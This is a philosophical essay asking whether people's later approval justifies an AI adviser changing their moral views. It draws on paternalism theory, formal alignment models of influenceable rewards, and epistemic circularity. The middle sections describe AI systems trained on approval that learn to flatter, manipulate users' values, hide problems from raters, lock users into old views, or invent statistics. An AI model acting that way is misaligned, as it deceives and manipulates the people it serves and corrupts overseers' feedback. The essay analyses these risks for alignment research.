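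Someone who changes another person's moral views will often be in the same position as the deaf baby's parents. The daughter the adviser persuaded is glad she changed her mind, but she would probably also have been glad to go on looking after her father if it had never spoken to her. The adviser would have a better case if she would otherwise have regretted the years she spent on him, but the poll doesn't measure that.

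### Consent after the event

The older debate about later approval concerns paternalism, or interfering with people's freedom for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (1972) describes a parent's restrictions as "a wager" that the child will one day recognise their wisdom. Dworkin called this later approval future-oriented consent.

Howard treats the wager as a possible justification, so that parents may do something if they can predict that the child will reasonably endorse it. But Dworkin introduced it as a limit on parental power. Parents may interfere because children can't yet judge well and can come to serious and permanent harm. The wager limits how they may interfere, and it is much easier to defend as a limit than as a permission in its own right.

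Dworkin didn't extend the wager to adults. Some philosophers had argued that adults often reason as badly as children, so forcing them to do something only carries out what they would want if they were rational. Dworkin thought this disguised the interference. He asked instead what protections fully rational people would agree to in advance, as a sort of insurance, for instance against dangerous, irreversible decisions. He also noted that people are more reluctant to accept interference when the disagreement is about values. Most would restrain a man who thinks he will float upwards if he jumps out of a window. They would hesitate more to force a seat belt on a man who knows the risks of driving without one but finds it too much trouble, although he too might change his mind after a crash.

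Rosemary Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, made consent the foundation of a general theory of when paternalism is justified. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, reports that one of her conditions requires the person either to consent explicitly beforehand, or to consent afterwards or be disposed to do so if asked or given some relevant information. Taken alone, this condition would justify any intervention that also made people agree to it. Carter therefore limited which later consent counts, to deal with cases like brainwashing, where the intervention itself produces the consent.

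Such a limit is hard to draw precisely. If it excluded every consent that an intervention helped to cause, it would also exclude much of what grown children thank their parents for. Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, suggests looking at how the intervention causes the consent. Brainwashing bypasses a person's reason, whereas a pedestrian dragged back from an unsafe bridge can still think about it and decide whether he minds. Chwang adds that if the victim of brainwashing had an opinion beforehand, that opinion counts for more than the later one. He admits that he hasn't said in general which causes are acceptable, but he points out that prior consent has the same problem. Someone could brainwash you today into agreeing to an operation tomorrow, and nobody concludes from this that prior consent is worthless.

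Chwang also distinguishes consent from gratitude. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and it turns out that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You may be very glad he did it and still want him to pay for the bag. On Chwang's account, consenting afterwards means not minding what someone did, and so giving up any claim to compensation. Either consent or gladness can occur without the other. In a similar example from Howard, a father gambles his child's college fund on slot machines and quadruples it. The child may be happy to have the money and still think he was wrong to risk it.

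People may also change their minds more than once. Chwang discusses Tziporah Kasachkoff's question about someone who becomes grateful for an intervention and later regrets it. He replies that people waver beforehand too, and that it isn't obvious which of their opinions should prevail. The latest one isn't always the best, because the person may have been calmer or better informed at another time. So even if the adviser's respondents had all consented when it asked them a month later, the adviser would need a reason to give their opinions then priority over those they held a year later or the day before they met it.

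### Asking people who have tried both

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed deciding which of two pleasures is more valuable by asking people who have experienced both. If all or nearly all of them clearly prefer one, it is the better pleasure. People who have known only one are not competent to judge. Dworkin quotes a similar remark from Mill's *Principles of Political Economy*, that "the uncultivated cannot be competent judges of cultivation".

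The adviser could claim that its poll is a test of this kind, since all 100 respondents have held both views of what children owe their parents, whereas someone who has never doubted the duty knows only one. But Mill told his judges to disregard any feeling of moral obligation to prefer one of the pleasures. The respondents can't do that, because an obligation is what they have to judge.

A further objection is that experience changes the judge. A man who has spent 20 years learning to love opera may no longer be able to enjoy the songs he danced to at 18. He has experienced both pleasures, but he can now compare opera only with his memory of enjoying the songs. Mill suggested that people who give up higher pleasures for lower ones have first lost the capacity for the higher ones. He may often have been right, but the same explanation can discredit people who prefer the higher pleasures.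 Similarly, if a daughter no longer feels anything when her father sounds lonely on the phone, her preference for her new view doesn't show whether she has got over a confused sense of guilt or lost the ability to notice something that mattered.

Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, takes up a related problem about advice. Cecile can't imagine what it would be like to have children, so she asks her friends. Each friend knows only one of the two lives from experience. Some may belittle the life they missed, and others may envy it. Harman thinks Cecile can still learn from them, provided she finds out why they say what they do. She gets evidence from a mother who can say what she gained, what she gave up and what the other life would have offered. If a mother says her life is better only because she would otherwise not have her son, she is describing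 her attachment to him.

Harman also describes a mysterious box that everyone who opened it is glad to have opened. These people also seem to be living more fulfilling lives, which an observer can notice without relying on their verdict. An observer has no comparable evidence in the adviser's case. If its respondents have more free weekends and sleep better, this may be good for them, but they might enjoy the same benefits if they were neglecting a real duty.

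### What children thank their parents for

The strongest argument for treating later gladness as a justification is that education and child-rearing seem impossible to justify without it. A two-year-old who is learning not to hit people has no considered view of violence for her parents to respect. When she approves of the lesson as an adult, she relies on values it helped to give her. Chwang, following Haley Richmond, observes that almost any successful upbringing works like this. Howard makes the same point about piano lessons, which a child may dread at the time and be glad of later because they taught her to love music. If approval counted for nothing whenever the change had helped to produce it, a good teacher could learn nothing from former pupils' thanks.

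This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses an endorsement merely because the change caused it, but it doesn't show that endorsement justifies the teaching. Parents in a religious cult, to use Chwang's example, also give their children the values by which the children later approve of their upbringing. If both kinds of family can expect gratitude, gratitude isn't what makes one upbringing acceptable and the other not. Good parents can usually offer other reasons for what they teach. Hitting hurts people, and a child who learns to read can find out for herself whether her parents were right about other things. Her parents would be justified in teaching her to read and not to hit even if she never thanked them.

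Ingratitude may be more informative than gratitude. If children grow up, see how other families live and conclude that their parents wronged them, the parents have lost Dworkin's wager and ought to ask why. This doesn't prove that the parents did wrong, because some ungrateful children are mistaken. But parents who expect to lose the wager need a very good reason to go ahead.

Expected approval is most useful when parents don't understand what they are choosing. Howard points out that hearing parents can't know what it will be like for their child to grow up deaf. But the parents can ask deaf adults what they think of their own upbringing and, if the answers agree, rely on them without fully understanding the reasons. Howard thinks that even here the approval seems to be evidence of some further reason for the choice.

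Parents also can't avoid shaping a child's values, because leaving her to pick them up from whoever is around shapes them too. The adviser didn't have to shape its respondents' values. They were adults with a view of their own, and it could have left that view alone or asked them whether they wanted to discuss it.

On the other hand, the adviser may not have interfered with anyone's freedom. The debate about paternalism is mainly about coercion, and someone who offers an adult an honest argument doesn't need her later consent to justify it. If the adviser argued honestly, its method was legitimate even if all 100 people were sorry afterwards. But if it made up statistics, their gladness doesn't excuse it, just as the scorpion doesn't excuse the prankster. They might decide that they don't mind, but they would first have to find out what it did, and they don't learn that from the poll.

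The adviser would learn more about whether the new view is better by asking people why they are glad of the change. One respondent might answer that she has been happier since she stopped visiting her father, which may be a good reason to be glad. Another might say that she used to think every gift creates a debt, and now thinks that a gift nobody asked for creates none. Her father could dispute that, and whether he would be right doesn't depend on how glad she is to believe it.

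## What happens when a system is rewarded for later approval

Suppose the adviser's developer now starts to train it on people's answers, so that it does more of whatever came before a "better" and less of whatever came before a "worse". In the earlier example, 99% of people flattered into bad views approved, as did 90% of those led to good views by honest argument. If the adviser begins by flattering half of its users and arguing honestly with the rest, 94.5% approve and half have improved. Training makes flattery more common because more people approve of it. Once the adviser only flatters, 99% approve and nobody has improved. A developer who looked only at the poll would think the adviser was getting better.

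Training that reinforces whatever earns approval can produce a flatterer, even if the developer doesn't want one and the adviser doesn't plan to become one. In the flattery experiments described earlier, people rated flattering assistants more highly, so a gap of this kind is realistic, though nobody knows how large it would be for moral views after a month.

### A reward that the system can change

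Engineers commonly model a system that learns from rewards as a Markov decision process. The world is in some state, the system acts, the world moves to a new state with some probability, and a reward function scores the step. The system tries to learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that gives the highest expected total reward. A fixed reward function represents what people want.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let it change. Others had studied narrower versions of the problem, but Carroll and colleagues gave it a general formal language. Their model has five parts:

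- *S*, the possible states of the world.
- Θ, the possible states of the person. Each state θ covers anything that affects her evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods.
- *A*, the actions open to the AI.
- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that action *a* moves the world from *s* to *s′* and the person from θ to θ′.
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that a person in state θ gives to that step.

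Because θ′ depends on *a*, the AI's action can change the person who scores it. In the model, people can also score situations they aren't in. A sober person can have a firm opinion about what his friends should do when he is drunk, and may disagree with it once he is drunk.

The main example concerns Bob and an AI that can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, or keeps him one. If the AI does nothing, he goes back to his ordinary self. His scores for each step are:

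| | AI shows the content | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bob | −100 | +10 |
| Conspiracy theorist Bob | +100 | −100 |

Ordinary Bob never wants to see the content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy theorist Bob always wants to see it, even if he were to lose interest. No policy is best by both sets of values, so someone has to decide which Bob's scores count.

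### Which Bob does the judging

There are three obvious choices. The AI could maximise the scores of Bob as he is at the start, of Bob as he is at each moment, or of Bob as he is at the end. Over *n* steps, beginning with ordinary Bob, the totals are:

| Whose values count | Always show the content | Always do nothing | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | −100*n* | 10*n* | Do nothing |
| Momentary | −100 + 100(*n* − 1) | 10*n* | Show it, if there are at least three steps |
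| Final | 100*n* | 10*n* | Show it, even if there is only one step |

The momentary objective scores each exposure by the values Bob holds at the time. Ordinary Bob dislikes the first exposure and scores it at −100, but it changes him so that he scores every later one at +100. After two steps the AI's total is 0, compared with 20 if it had done nothing. After three steps its total is 100, compared with 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two sets of values, where the change can't be reversed. If the changed person's long-run average score is higher than any the AI could get without changing him, the momentary objective favours the change once the AI plans far enough ahead.

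A defender of momentary values might reply that ordinary Bob has set his score too low. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should object more strongly the longer the AI could benefit from converting him. But the converted Bob could then raise his scores too, and neither would have a reason to stop. It is also unclear whether one Bob's −100 and the other's +100 measure the same thing, which they must for the scores to be added.

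Scoring the AI by Bob's final values removes even the initial penalty. The AI shows Bob the content, the content changes him, and the changed Bob scores that step at +100. Ordinary Bob's −100 is never counted. Under this rule, the AI's target is the result of the poll, and only people who have already been through the conversation judge whether it was good.

Rewarding a system for later approval has a reasonable basis, because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. An adviser that had no influence on those later judgments could learn a lot from them. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles the final-values objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. The resemblance is loose, since comparing answers changes few raters' values. But an answer can still get a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding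 authoritative or hiding a problem.

Limiting how far ahead a system plans doesn't reliably solve the problem. It would protect Bob under momentary values, but not under final ones. Some influence is also rewarded before its harm appears. Clickbait, for instance, scores well at first but later leaves readers disillusioned, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

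### Loyalty to the starting view

Judging the AI by Bob's initial values protects him if he starts out as his ordinary self. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the best policy by that standard is to keep showing him conspiracy content. If he then drifts back to his old self by chance and asks the AI to stop, it will still act on the values he has just given up and show him more until he relapses. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because he will keep giving the same answer as long as the AI keeps him a conspiracy theorist.

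This could affect moral views, as in the case of the father who used to hit his children. An assistant that served his original values would help him find effective punishments. If he started to have doubts, it would gain by talking him out of them.

Rewarding an AI according to people's initial values doesn't even prevent it from changing those people. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. The AI encourages him until he becomes one. He then finds that he hates the life, but the AI keeps encouraging him because its reward still depends on what he valued as a young man.

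### Two attempts at a remedy

One alternative is to judge each step by the values the person would have had at that time if the AI had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues note that earlier researchers had used similar objectives. The AI maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σθ P(θₜ = θ | the AI does nothing) × *R*θ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁)

The AI leaves ordinary Bob alone if he would have stayed as he was. If the father would have come to doubt the punishments anyway, the assistant's standard changes as his view does, so it has no reason to hold him to his old view.

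This requires estimating how people would have developed without the AI, which a developer might do with comparison groups. It also treats that development as the right standard, although the AI isn't the only thing that can corrupt people. If Bob's friends would have turned him into a conspiracy theorist by June, then under this standard the AI should give him what a conspiracy theorist wants from June onward. The AI also isn't rewarded for helping someone understand more than she would have alone, unless she would have approved given the views she would otherwise have held. Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI, so it still pushes him into a life he hates.

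The other remedy is their own. The AI may follow a policy only if every reachable set of values scores it at least as highly as doing nothing:

EUθ(policy) ≥ EUθ(doing nothing), for every reachable θ

EUθ is the expected total score according to θ, and a set of values is reachable if some policy could bring it about. Among the policies that pass, the AI picks one for which any passing alternative that scores higher by one set of values scores lower by another. A reading lesson might pass if the child would be glad of it both before and after learning to read.

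Bob's AI passes the test only if it does nothing. Ordinary Bob scores each step that shows the content at −100, compared with +10 for doing nothing, so he vetoes every policy that might show it. Conspiracy theorist Bob hates inaction, but he can't veto it because the test compares each policy with inaction, and inaction always ties with itself. The test therefore won't detect any harm the AI would do by doing nothing.

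The test also becomes stricter as the AI becomes more persuasive, because the AI could lead a person to more sets of values, and she would have to approve under each of them. An adviser that could talk people into either of two views of what they owe their parents would need their approval under both. If it could also convince someone that nobody should ever discuss her morals with her, that possible version of her would veto the conversation, even though the adviser never intended to convince her of this. Carroll and colleagues accept that their test will often permit nothing, and suggest that developers in that position might ask whether they should build the system at all.

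### Diana on the couch

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. A nudge would energise her, and she would then score nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100. She would also want the AI to nudge her on future evenings when she was tired and didn't want it to.

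These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would say that the AI should leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch, but an objective that depends only on the numbers can't recommend both. If the AI is scored by final values, it gets Diana to the gym but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist. If it is scored by initial values, it leaves both of them as they are. In their own assessment, Carroll and colleagues put a question mark beside nudging Diana, since a tired adult may be entitled to spend her evening on the couch. But their argument doesn't depend on what is best for her. If any two cases have the same numbers but different right answers, no general formula for combining the scores will get both right.

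One objection is that the model ignores the facts that conspiracy theories are usually false and exercise is usually healthy. If it included them, Bob's case and Diana's would no longer look alike. Carroll and colleagues concede that their argument relies partly on such omissions, but they doubt that developers could ever list everything that matters and get people to score it correctly.

The objection helps less with the two groups of 100 that the adviser talked into opposite views of parents. If both groups are pleased afterwards, one may be like Bob and the other like Diana. Facts about the conversations would show whether the adviser had argued honestly with both, but we would need an opinion about parents to say which group now has the better view.

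### Approval as a limit

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the same model. They think the veto test is too conservative because a system that followed it would often do nothing. They also think AI systems can't avoid influencing what people value. They propose instead that a system should pursue people's well-being within five limits, one of which is later endorsement. This limit requires a person's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by the values she has at the end, to stay below a set tolerance.

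Approval does less damage as a limit than as a target, because once a system is within the tolerance, winning more approval doesn't help it satisfy the limit. But the limit still depends on the dissatisfaction of a person the system has changed. If a plan would leave her full of regret, the system could drop the plan, or it could keep the plan and change her until she no longer minded.

Kanwal and Tran therefore add a limit on influence. Let Δ(*t*) be the distance at time *t* between the values a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as no system at all. The limit has two parts:

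Σₜ Δ(*t*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ for every *t*

*B* is a budget for the total influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend δ to limit how fast a person may change. As written, δ limits how far she may ever be from the baseline, whether she got there in a day or over ten years. The budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If one conversation moves someone by one unit and the change lasts, it has used up 30 units after 30 days, and it will eventually exceed any budget. A change that wears off uses less of the budget, even if it was for the worse and the lasting one was for the better. Kanwal and Tran present their formulas as a sketch, and these problems may be easy to fix. Choosing the baseline is harder. They suggest a human tutor for education, and admit that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is inadequate when their existing values involve addiction, violence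 or discrimination.

A further limit forbids the system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that people's values depend on. This would separate Bob from Diana, because it depends on whether the content is true, which the scores leave out. It would also stop the adviser from using an invented statistic. But Kanwal and Tran say explicitly that it covers factual error and not moral disagreement, so an adviser that argued honestly for the wrong view of parents could still satisfy it.

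### When the answers go back into the adviser

A developer who trains the adviser on people's answers also affects what the adviser tells them next. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a loop can mislead a whole population, even if nobody rewards approval.

In their model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person regularly takes her own noisy measurement. She also hears an estimate from an AI and treats it as independent evidence, although the AI computed it from everyone's earlier opinions, including hers. She therefore counts her own opinion twice. The AI learns her new, more confident opinion and passes it on to the others, who make the same mistake. It is as if Roxanne adjusted her fuel gauge to match the dipstick every month, then marked a new dipstick from the gauge, and grew more confident each time they agreed.

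The outcome depends on trust. Suppose there are *N* − 1 people and one AI. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean trusting it as much as one's own. The group's estimates almost surely settle on the truth if

(*N* − 1) λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1

and almost surely fail to if the product is greater than 1. With 100 people, it is enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1. Real evidence accumulates at a steady rate, one measurement at a time, but above the threshold the recycled confidence multiplies with every round. Errors in the first few measurements grow so fast that later measurements can't correct them, and everyone ends up certain of the same wrong answer.

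The threshold may be harder to reach than it looks, since people give each opinion less weight in a large group. Qiu and colleagues also note that fact-checking and other sources of knowledge could correct people's beliefs. The model fits moral views less well than measurements because it assumes that there is a true answer and that everyone keeps getting fresh evidence of it. Philosophers disagree about whether either assumption holds for what children owe their parents. If there is a true answer but fresh evidence is rare, the group would have even less to correct its mistakes.

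Qiu and colleagues tested the loop with 100 simulated people, each played by a small language model, who repeatedly consulted an "authority" that only summarised the group's own opinions. On four topics from a Reddit debating forum, opinions started out varied but converged near one extreme. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics, because the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority and gave them no new facts.

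Qiu and colleagues also examined about 838,000 real conversations between people and OpenAI's GPT models over a year, measuring how varied users' ideas about morality, politics and religion were in what they wrote. Variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three model updates they could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and aren't sure what caused the drops. What people write to a chatbot can also become less varied without anyone changing their mind, for example if more of them start using it for the same kind of homework.

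### Asking Claude about its own constitution

Anthropic does something similar, except that the AI's values are the ones that change. It trains its assistant, Claude, on a document that describes the values it wants Claude to have, and asks Claude models what they think of the document. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude will examine these values carefully and endorse them. Claude models commented on drafts and wrote the first version of some passages. According to Anthropic's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude also uses the document to produce training material for future models, including rankings of possible answers. So each model may help shape the values of the next one, and Anthropic can then ask that model what it thinks of the document.

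An outsider's notes, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, on one of Anthropic's reports about its models record that all the models consistently endorse honesty. But a company that trained a model just as thoroughly on a worse document could expect the model to endorse that document too, so the endorsement is little evidence that the document behind it is good (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

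Askell and colleagues at Anthropic ask Claude not to undermine human oversight even when it is confident in its own reasoning, and they want it to be safe whether or not it accepts their arguments for this. Their reason is that training is imperfect and may produce a model with mistaken views or harmful values. Such a model might sincerely endorse those values, so in practice Anthropic gives less weight to approval that it helped to produce.

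It does ask to hear about any disagreement that survives careful reflection. Like a "worse" in the adviser's poll, such disagreement would be more informative than agreement, because training pushes toward agreement. But the document also invites Claude to question and challenge anything in it, so training may also produce some disagreement, such as a few polite objections.

Askell and colleagues also want Claude's endorsement because they think values an agent has examined and accepted hold up better under pressure than values others have imposed on it. This reason doesn't require the endorsement to be evidence of anything. The claim is plausible, but it applies to bad values too. If training has given Claude a mistaken value, Claude's endorsement would make the mistake harder to correct, which is one reason to keep the oversight.

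The constitution also uses endorsement as a standard for how people rely on Claude. It accepts forms of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection", such as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn to write it. That person can reflect on the arrangement without much help from Claude. But a woman who has taken Claude's advice about her father for a year would reflect using moral views that Claude had helped form.

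## Whether all moral progress is judged from inside

A woman who has never used an AI also judges her moral views by views she got from other people. Her parents, her school and a few novels shaped what she thinks she owes her father, and she has no moral opinions from any other source to check them against. Defenders of the poll therefore say it is no worse than any other way of recognising moral progress, and they can cite the circular defence of the senses in support.

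### A stone instead of bread

Alston examined several attempts to defend perception without relying on it. One argument is that people who trust their senses can predict and control much of what happens around them, and generally agree about what they see. But we have to look to check whether a prediction came true, and listen to learn whether other people agree. Another argument is that people with unreliable senses could never have learned a common language, so they couldn't have asked whether their senses were reliable. Alston replied that we know how people learn languages only from observing them. Without observation, we couldn't rule out that babies are born able to speak.

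Alston's defence of circular arguments depends on the claim that seeing a tree can be enough to justify me in believing that it is there. If I also needed a justified belief that my eyesight is reliable, it is hard to see why the two together would be enough. By the same reasoning, I would need a further justified belief about how reliable that combination is, and so on without end. At some point something has to be enough without further support, and Alston saw no reason why it shouldn't be the seeing. He did conclude that nobody can show all of their beliefs to be justified at once. We can support any one belief as securely as we like, but we can't also support every belief that this support relies on.

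But a crystal-ball gazer can say all this too. In a 1993 passage that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Alston admitted that defending perception this way was "to offer a stone instead of bread". People ask about reliability because they want to know which sources to trust, and his defence doesn't help them choose.

Bondy's *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* turns this into an argument against all such reasoning. Bondy holds that evidence can justify a belief only if it isn't unreasonable to think that the belief would be true in most similar situations where the evidence looked the same. Crystal balls, tea leaves and gut feelings can all build up perfect records if nobody checks them against anything else. Such sources are common, so anyone who has only a record of this kind has a strong reason to doubt the source. We may still have other reasons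 to trust perception, but its own record isn't one of them.

Alston also had a practical answer. Nobody can stop forming beliefs by looking, remembering and reasoning, and nobody could defend a replacement for these habits without circular reasoning either. It is therefore sensible to carry on with "practices we could abandon or replace only with extreme difficulty". This supports relying on eyesight but not on crystal balls, which people can easily give up. It also supports relying on moral judgment but not on the adviser, because a person can stop asking the adviser for opinions about right and wrong even though she can't stop having them. After 30 years of daily advice, however, she might find the adviser nearly as hard to give up as reading, and the defence would then begin to cover it.

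But a habit that people can't give up may still mislead them. A sceptic can agree that it is practical to trust our eyes and still deny that we know anything by using them. Alston himself later dropped the argument.

### Too easy or impossible

Someone who wants to rule out the crystal ball might insist that a source can give a person knowledge only if she knows that the source is reliable. Stewart Cohen formulated this principle in 2002 and argued that theories without it face the problem of easy knowledge. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Alston, Goldman, Nozick and Sosa among the many philosophers who reject this principle.

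Cohen's principle does not settle which piece of knowledge has to come first. Someone could satisfy it by learning that the tank is full and that her gauge is reliable at the same moment, which is hardly less easy. A stricter version closes this gap by requiring her to know that the gauge is reliable before she learns anything from it. Applied to every source at once, the stricter version leads to an ancient puzzle called the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy states in roughly this form:

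1. We can know that a belief from some source is true only if we first know that the source is reliable.
2. We can know that a source is reliable only if we first know that some of the beliefs it gives us are true.

If both claims are correct, we can't know anything. Checking one source of belief against another doesn't help for long, because people have only a few sources and would soon have to rely on the one they set out to check.

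Thomas Reid responded by denying the second claim. He thought that we know directly, through a faculty he called common sense, that our other faculties are reliable. But by the stricter principle, we would have to know that common sense is reliable before we could learn anything through it, including that it is reliable. If we relax the principle so that we can use common sense to establish its own reliability, we allow something even easier than Roxanne's reasoning about her fuel gauge, since she at least kept a record. It would be more like believing a guru because he says he is reliable.

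In his 2003 paper *Is Knowledge Easy–or Impossible?*, James Van Cleve answered that knowledge is easy. He argued that the only alternative to scepticism is externalism, the view that facts a person is unaware of, such as the reliability of her eyesight, can help to justify her beliefs. On this view, some circular arguments have to be acceptable.

Critics of the poll face the same choice. If they object that the 100 respondents had no right to trust their moral judgment without first knowing that it was reliable, the same rule applies to them. Under that rule, they would have to know that their own moral judgment is reliable before they could know that it is wrong to hit a child, but they could check this only against things they already knew to be right or wrong. They would therefore have no moral knowledge with which to criticise the adviser or anyone else.

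### Circles that nobody has reason to question

Some circles may still be better than others. Michael Bergmann's *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004) makes the difference depend on doubt. Suppose I begin to doubt my colour vision. I then lose my justification for believing that the tomatoes in front of me are red. Listing other tomatoes I have seen to be red can't restore it, because every item on the list depends on the same eyesight, and this makes the circle malignant. The circle is benign if the question has never come up and nothing should have raised it, since my beliefs about the tomatoes are then justified and can support the conclusion that my colour vision is sound.

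According to *Epistemic circularity squared?* (2006), Bergmann concedes that circular beliefs can't answer a person's doubts about her own faculties, but thinks people seldom have such doubts. This seems true of moral judgment as a whole, since hardly anyone wonders whether she can tell right from wrong at all.

But a company that runs the poll is asking whether its adviser improves people's moral views, presumably because it doesn't know. Bergmann counts anyone who has considered a question and suspended judgment as having a doubt. So to the extent that the adviser's influence produced the respondents' answers, the company's reasoning is malignantly circular by a standard that a defender of circular reasoning proposed.

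The respondents are in a better position than the company. A daughter who has never wondered about the adviser may be entitled to rely on her new view of parents until something gives her a reason to doubt it. Learning that the adviser had talked another 100 people into the opposite view, and that they were just as pleased, would give her such a reason.

This has the awkward consequence that a person who never asks questions seems better justified than one who does. Bergmann can answer that some people ought to have doubts and don't, and that their circular reasoning is malignant too. We then need to know when people ought to doubt an influence on their morals. An adviser that sets out to change someone's mind, and could as easily have changed it in the other direction, seems to give as strong a reason for doubt as any.

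### Rebuilding the ship

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, used the image of the ship several times, first in a 1913 essay on war economics. In the best-known version, from *Anti-Spengler* (1921), the sailors can never start again from the bottom. When they take out a beam, they must put in a new one at once, with the rest of the ship supporting them. They can use "the old beams and driftwood" to shape the ship "entirely anew", but only gradually. Neurath contrasted this with Descartes, who had wanted to tear down all knowledge and rebuild it from the ground up.

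W. V. Quine made Neurath's boat famous in *Word and Object* (1960). He thought philosophers had no position outside science from which to approve or condemn it. In his view, philosophers and scientists are in the same boat, and both correct some beliefs by relying on others. Any belief can be examined in turn, just as sailors can stand on a plank today and inspect it next year.

In 1968, Paul Lorenzen applied the image to language and objected that our ancestors could not have built the first raft unless they could swim, so we could also jump overboard and start again. In ethics, starting again would mean deriving moral principles from facts that have no moral content. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that this is impossible, which leaves us "little choice" but to appeal to human judgment in some form.

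In John Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, a person adjusts her moral principles and her judgments about particular cases to each other until they fit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the method is meant to deal with the worry that what we now accept is, in Catherine Elgin's words, "vulnerable to vagaries of history and personality". So people begin with considered judgments, which exclude any they made when upset or frightened, or when they stood to gain from the answer.

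Suppose that one of the adviser's respondents now accepts the principle that nobody owes anything for a gift they didn't ask for. She also thinks that she would owe something to a stranger who pulled her unconscious from a river, though she hadn't asked for help. She can't keep both views unchanged. She might try to conclude that she would owe the stranger nothing, but find that she can't believe it. She might restrict the principle to gifts that cost the giver little, but her father worked night shifts for years, so whether she owes him anything would be an open question again. Or she might decide that she owes both men thanks but not care. Whichever she chooses, she relies on some moral views to revise others, as Neurath's sailors rely on the planks they are not replacing.

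### Judging the end of duelling

Two hundred years ago, an English gentleman who refused a duel risked being thought a coward. Hardly anyone today regrets that duelling has disappeared. We think an insult isn't worth a life, and we don't think courage requires duelling, but we hold these views partly because we grew up in a society where people had stopped duelling. A committed duellist might think we will put up with anything.

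The best case for the poll starts from examples like this one:

1. Anyone who judges a past moral change has to use moral standards.
2. Her standards come partly from a history that includes the change.
3. Suppose that approval of a change is worthless as evidence whenever the change helped to produce the standards behind the approval.
4. Then nobody has good grounds for thinking that the end of duelling, or the abolition of slavery, was progress.
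5. But people do have good grounds for thinking so.
6. So approval isn't worthless merely because the change helped to produce it.

A sceptic can reject line 5, but she would then have to say that we have no good grounds for calling any moral change an improvement. By similar reasoning, she could not call any change a decline, so she could not complain that the adviser had made people worse. Some moral philosophers openly accept this circularity. Bondy, who rejects circular arguments, cites Russ Shafer-Landau's claim that people may sometimes be justified in believing question-begging ones.

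I think the argument is sound, but like the one about children's gratitude, it refutes only a blanket rule against relying on approval that a change helped to cause. People in a country that had revived duelling and raised two generations to admire it might also call the revival progress.

The word "partly" in line 2 also matters. English law already treated killing a man in a duel as murder. Duellists believed it was wrong to kill people over trifles, whatever they counted as a trifle, and they did not want their own sons shot. Opponents of duelling could appeal to these facts while duelling was still respectable, and we can appeal to them now.

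A change is self-ratifying if it alters the standards by which people later judge it, so that they tend to approve of it whether or not it was good. The end of duelling was probably self-ratifying to some degree, because each generation that grew up without duels found them stranger. This is less of a problem because duellists already held some of the views that count against duelling. If a change replaced everyone's views about killing, honour and sons all at once, people before and after it would share no such views to appeal to.

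Shaping someone's standards doesn't guarantee her approval, either. A church may teach a girl never to say what she doesn't believe, and at 17 she may find that she can't honestly recite the creed. She is then judging the church unfavorably by a standard it taught her.

### Consistent and still wrong

Neurath's ship appeals to coherentists, who think that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together rather than by resting on foundations. Coherentism can also satisfy Cohen's original principle, because when a person's beliefs fit together well enough, she comes to know particular facts and that her sources are reliable at the same time.

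According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Van Cleve objects that coherentism leaves knowledge as easy to get as before. A coherentist version of Roxanne would reason exactly as the original does, and would only be supposed to gain knowledge at a different moment. On a foundationalist theory she knows that the tank is full when she believes it, and on a coherentist theory she knows it once she adds the belief about the gauge. Ernest Sosa tried to address this by distinguishing animal knowledge, which needs only a true belief from a reliable source, from reflective knowledge, which also needs a coherent view of one's sources. But Roxanne's reasoning would give her reflective knowledge as easily as animal knowledge.

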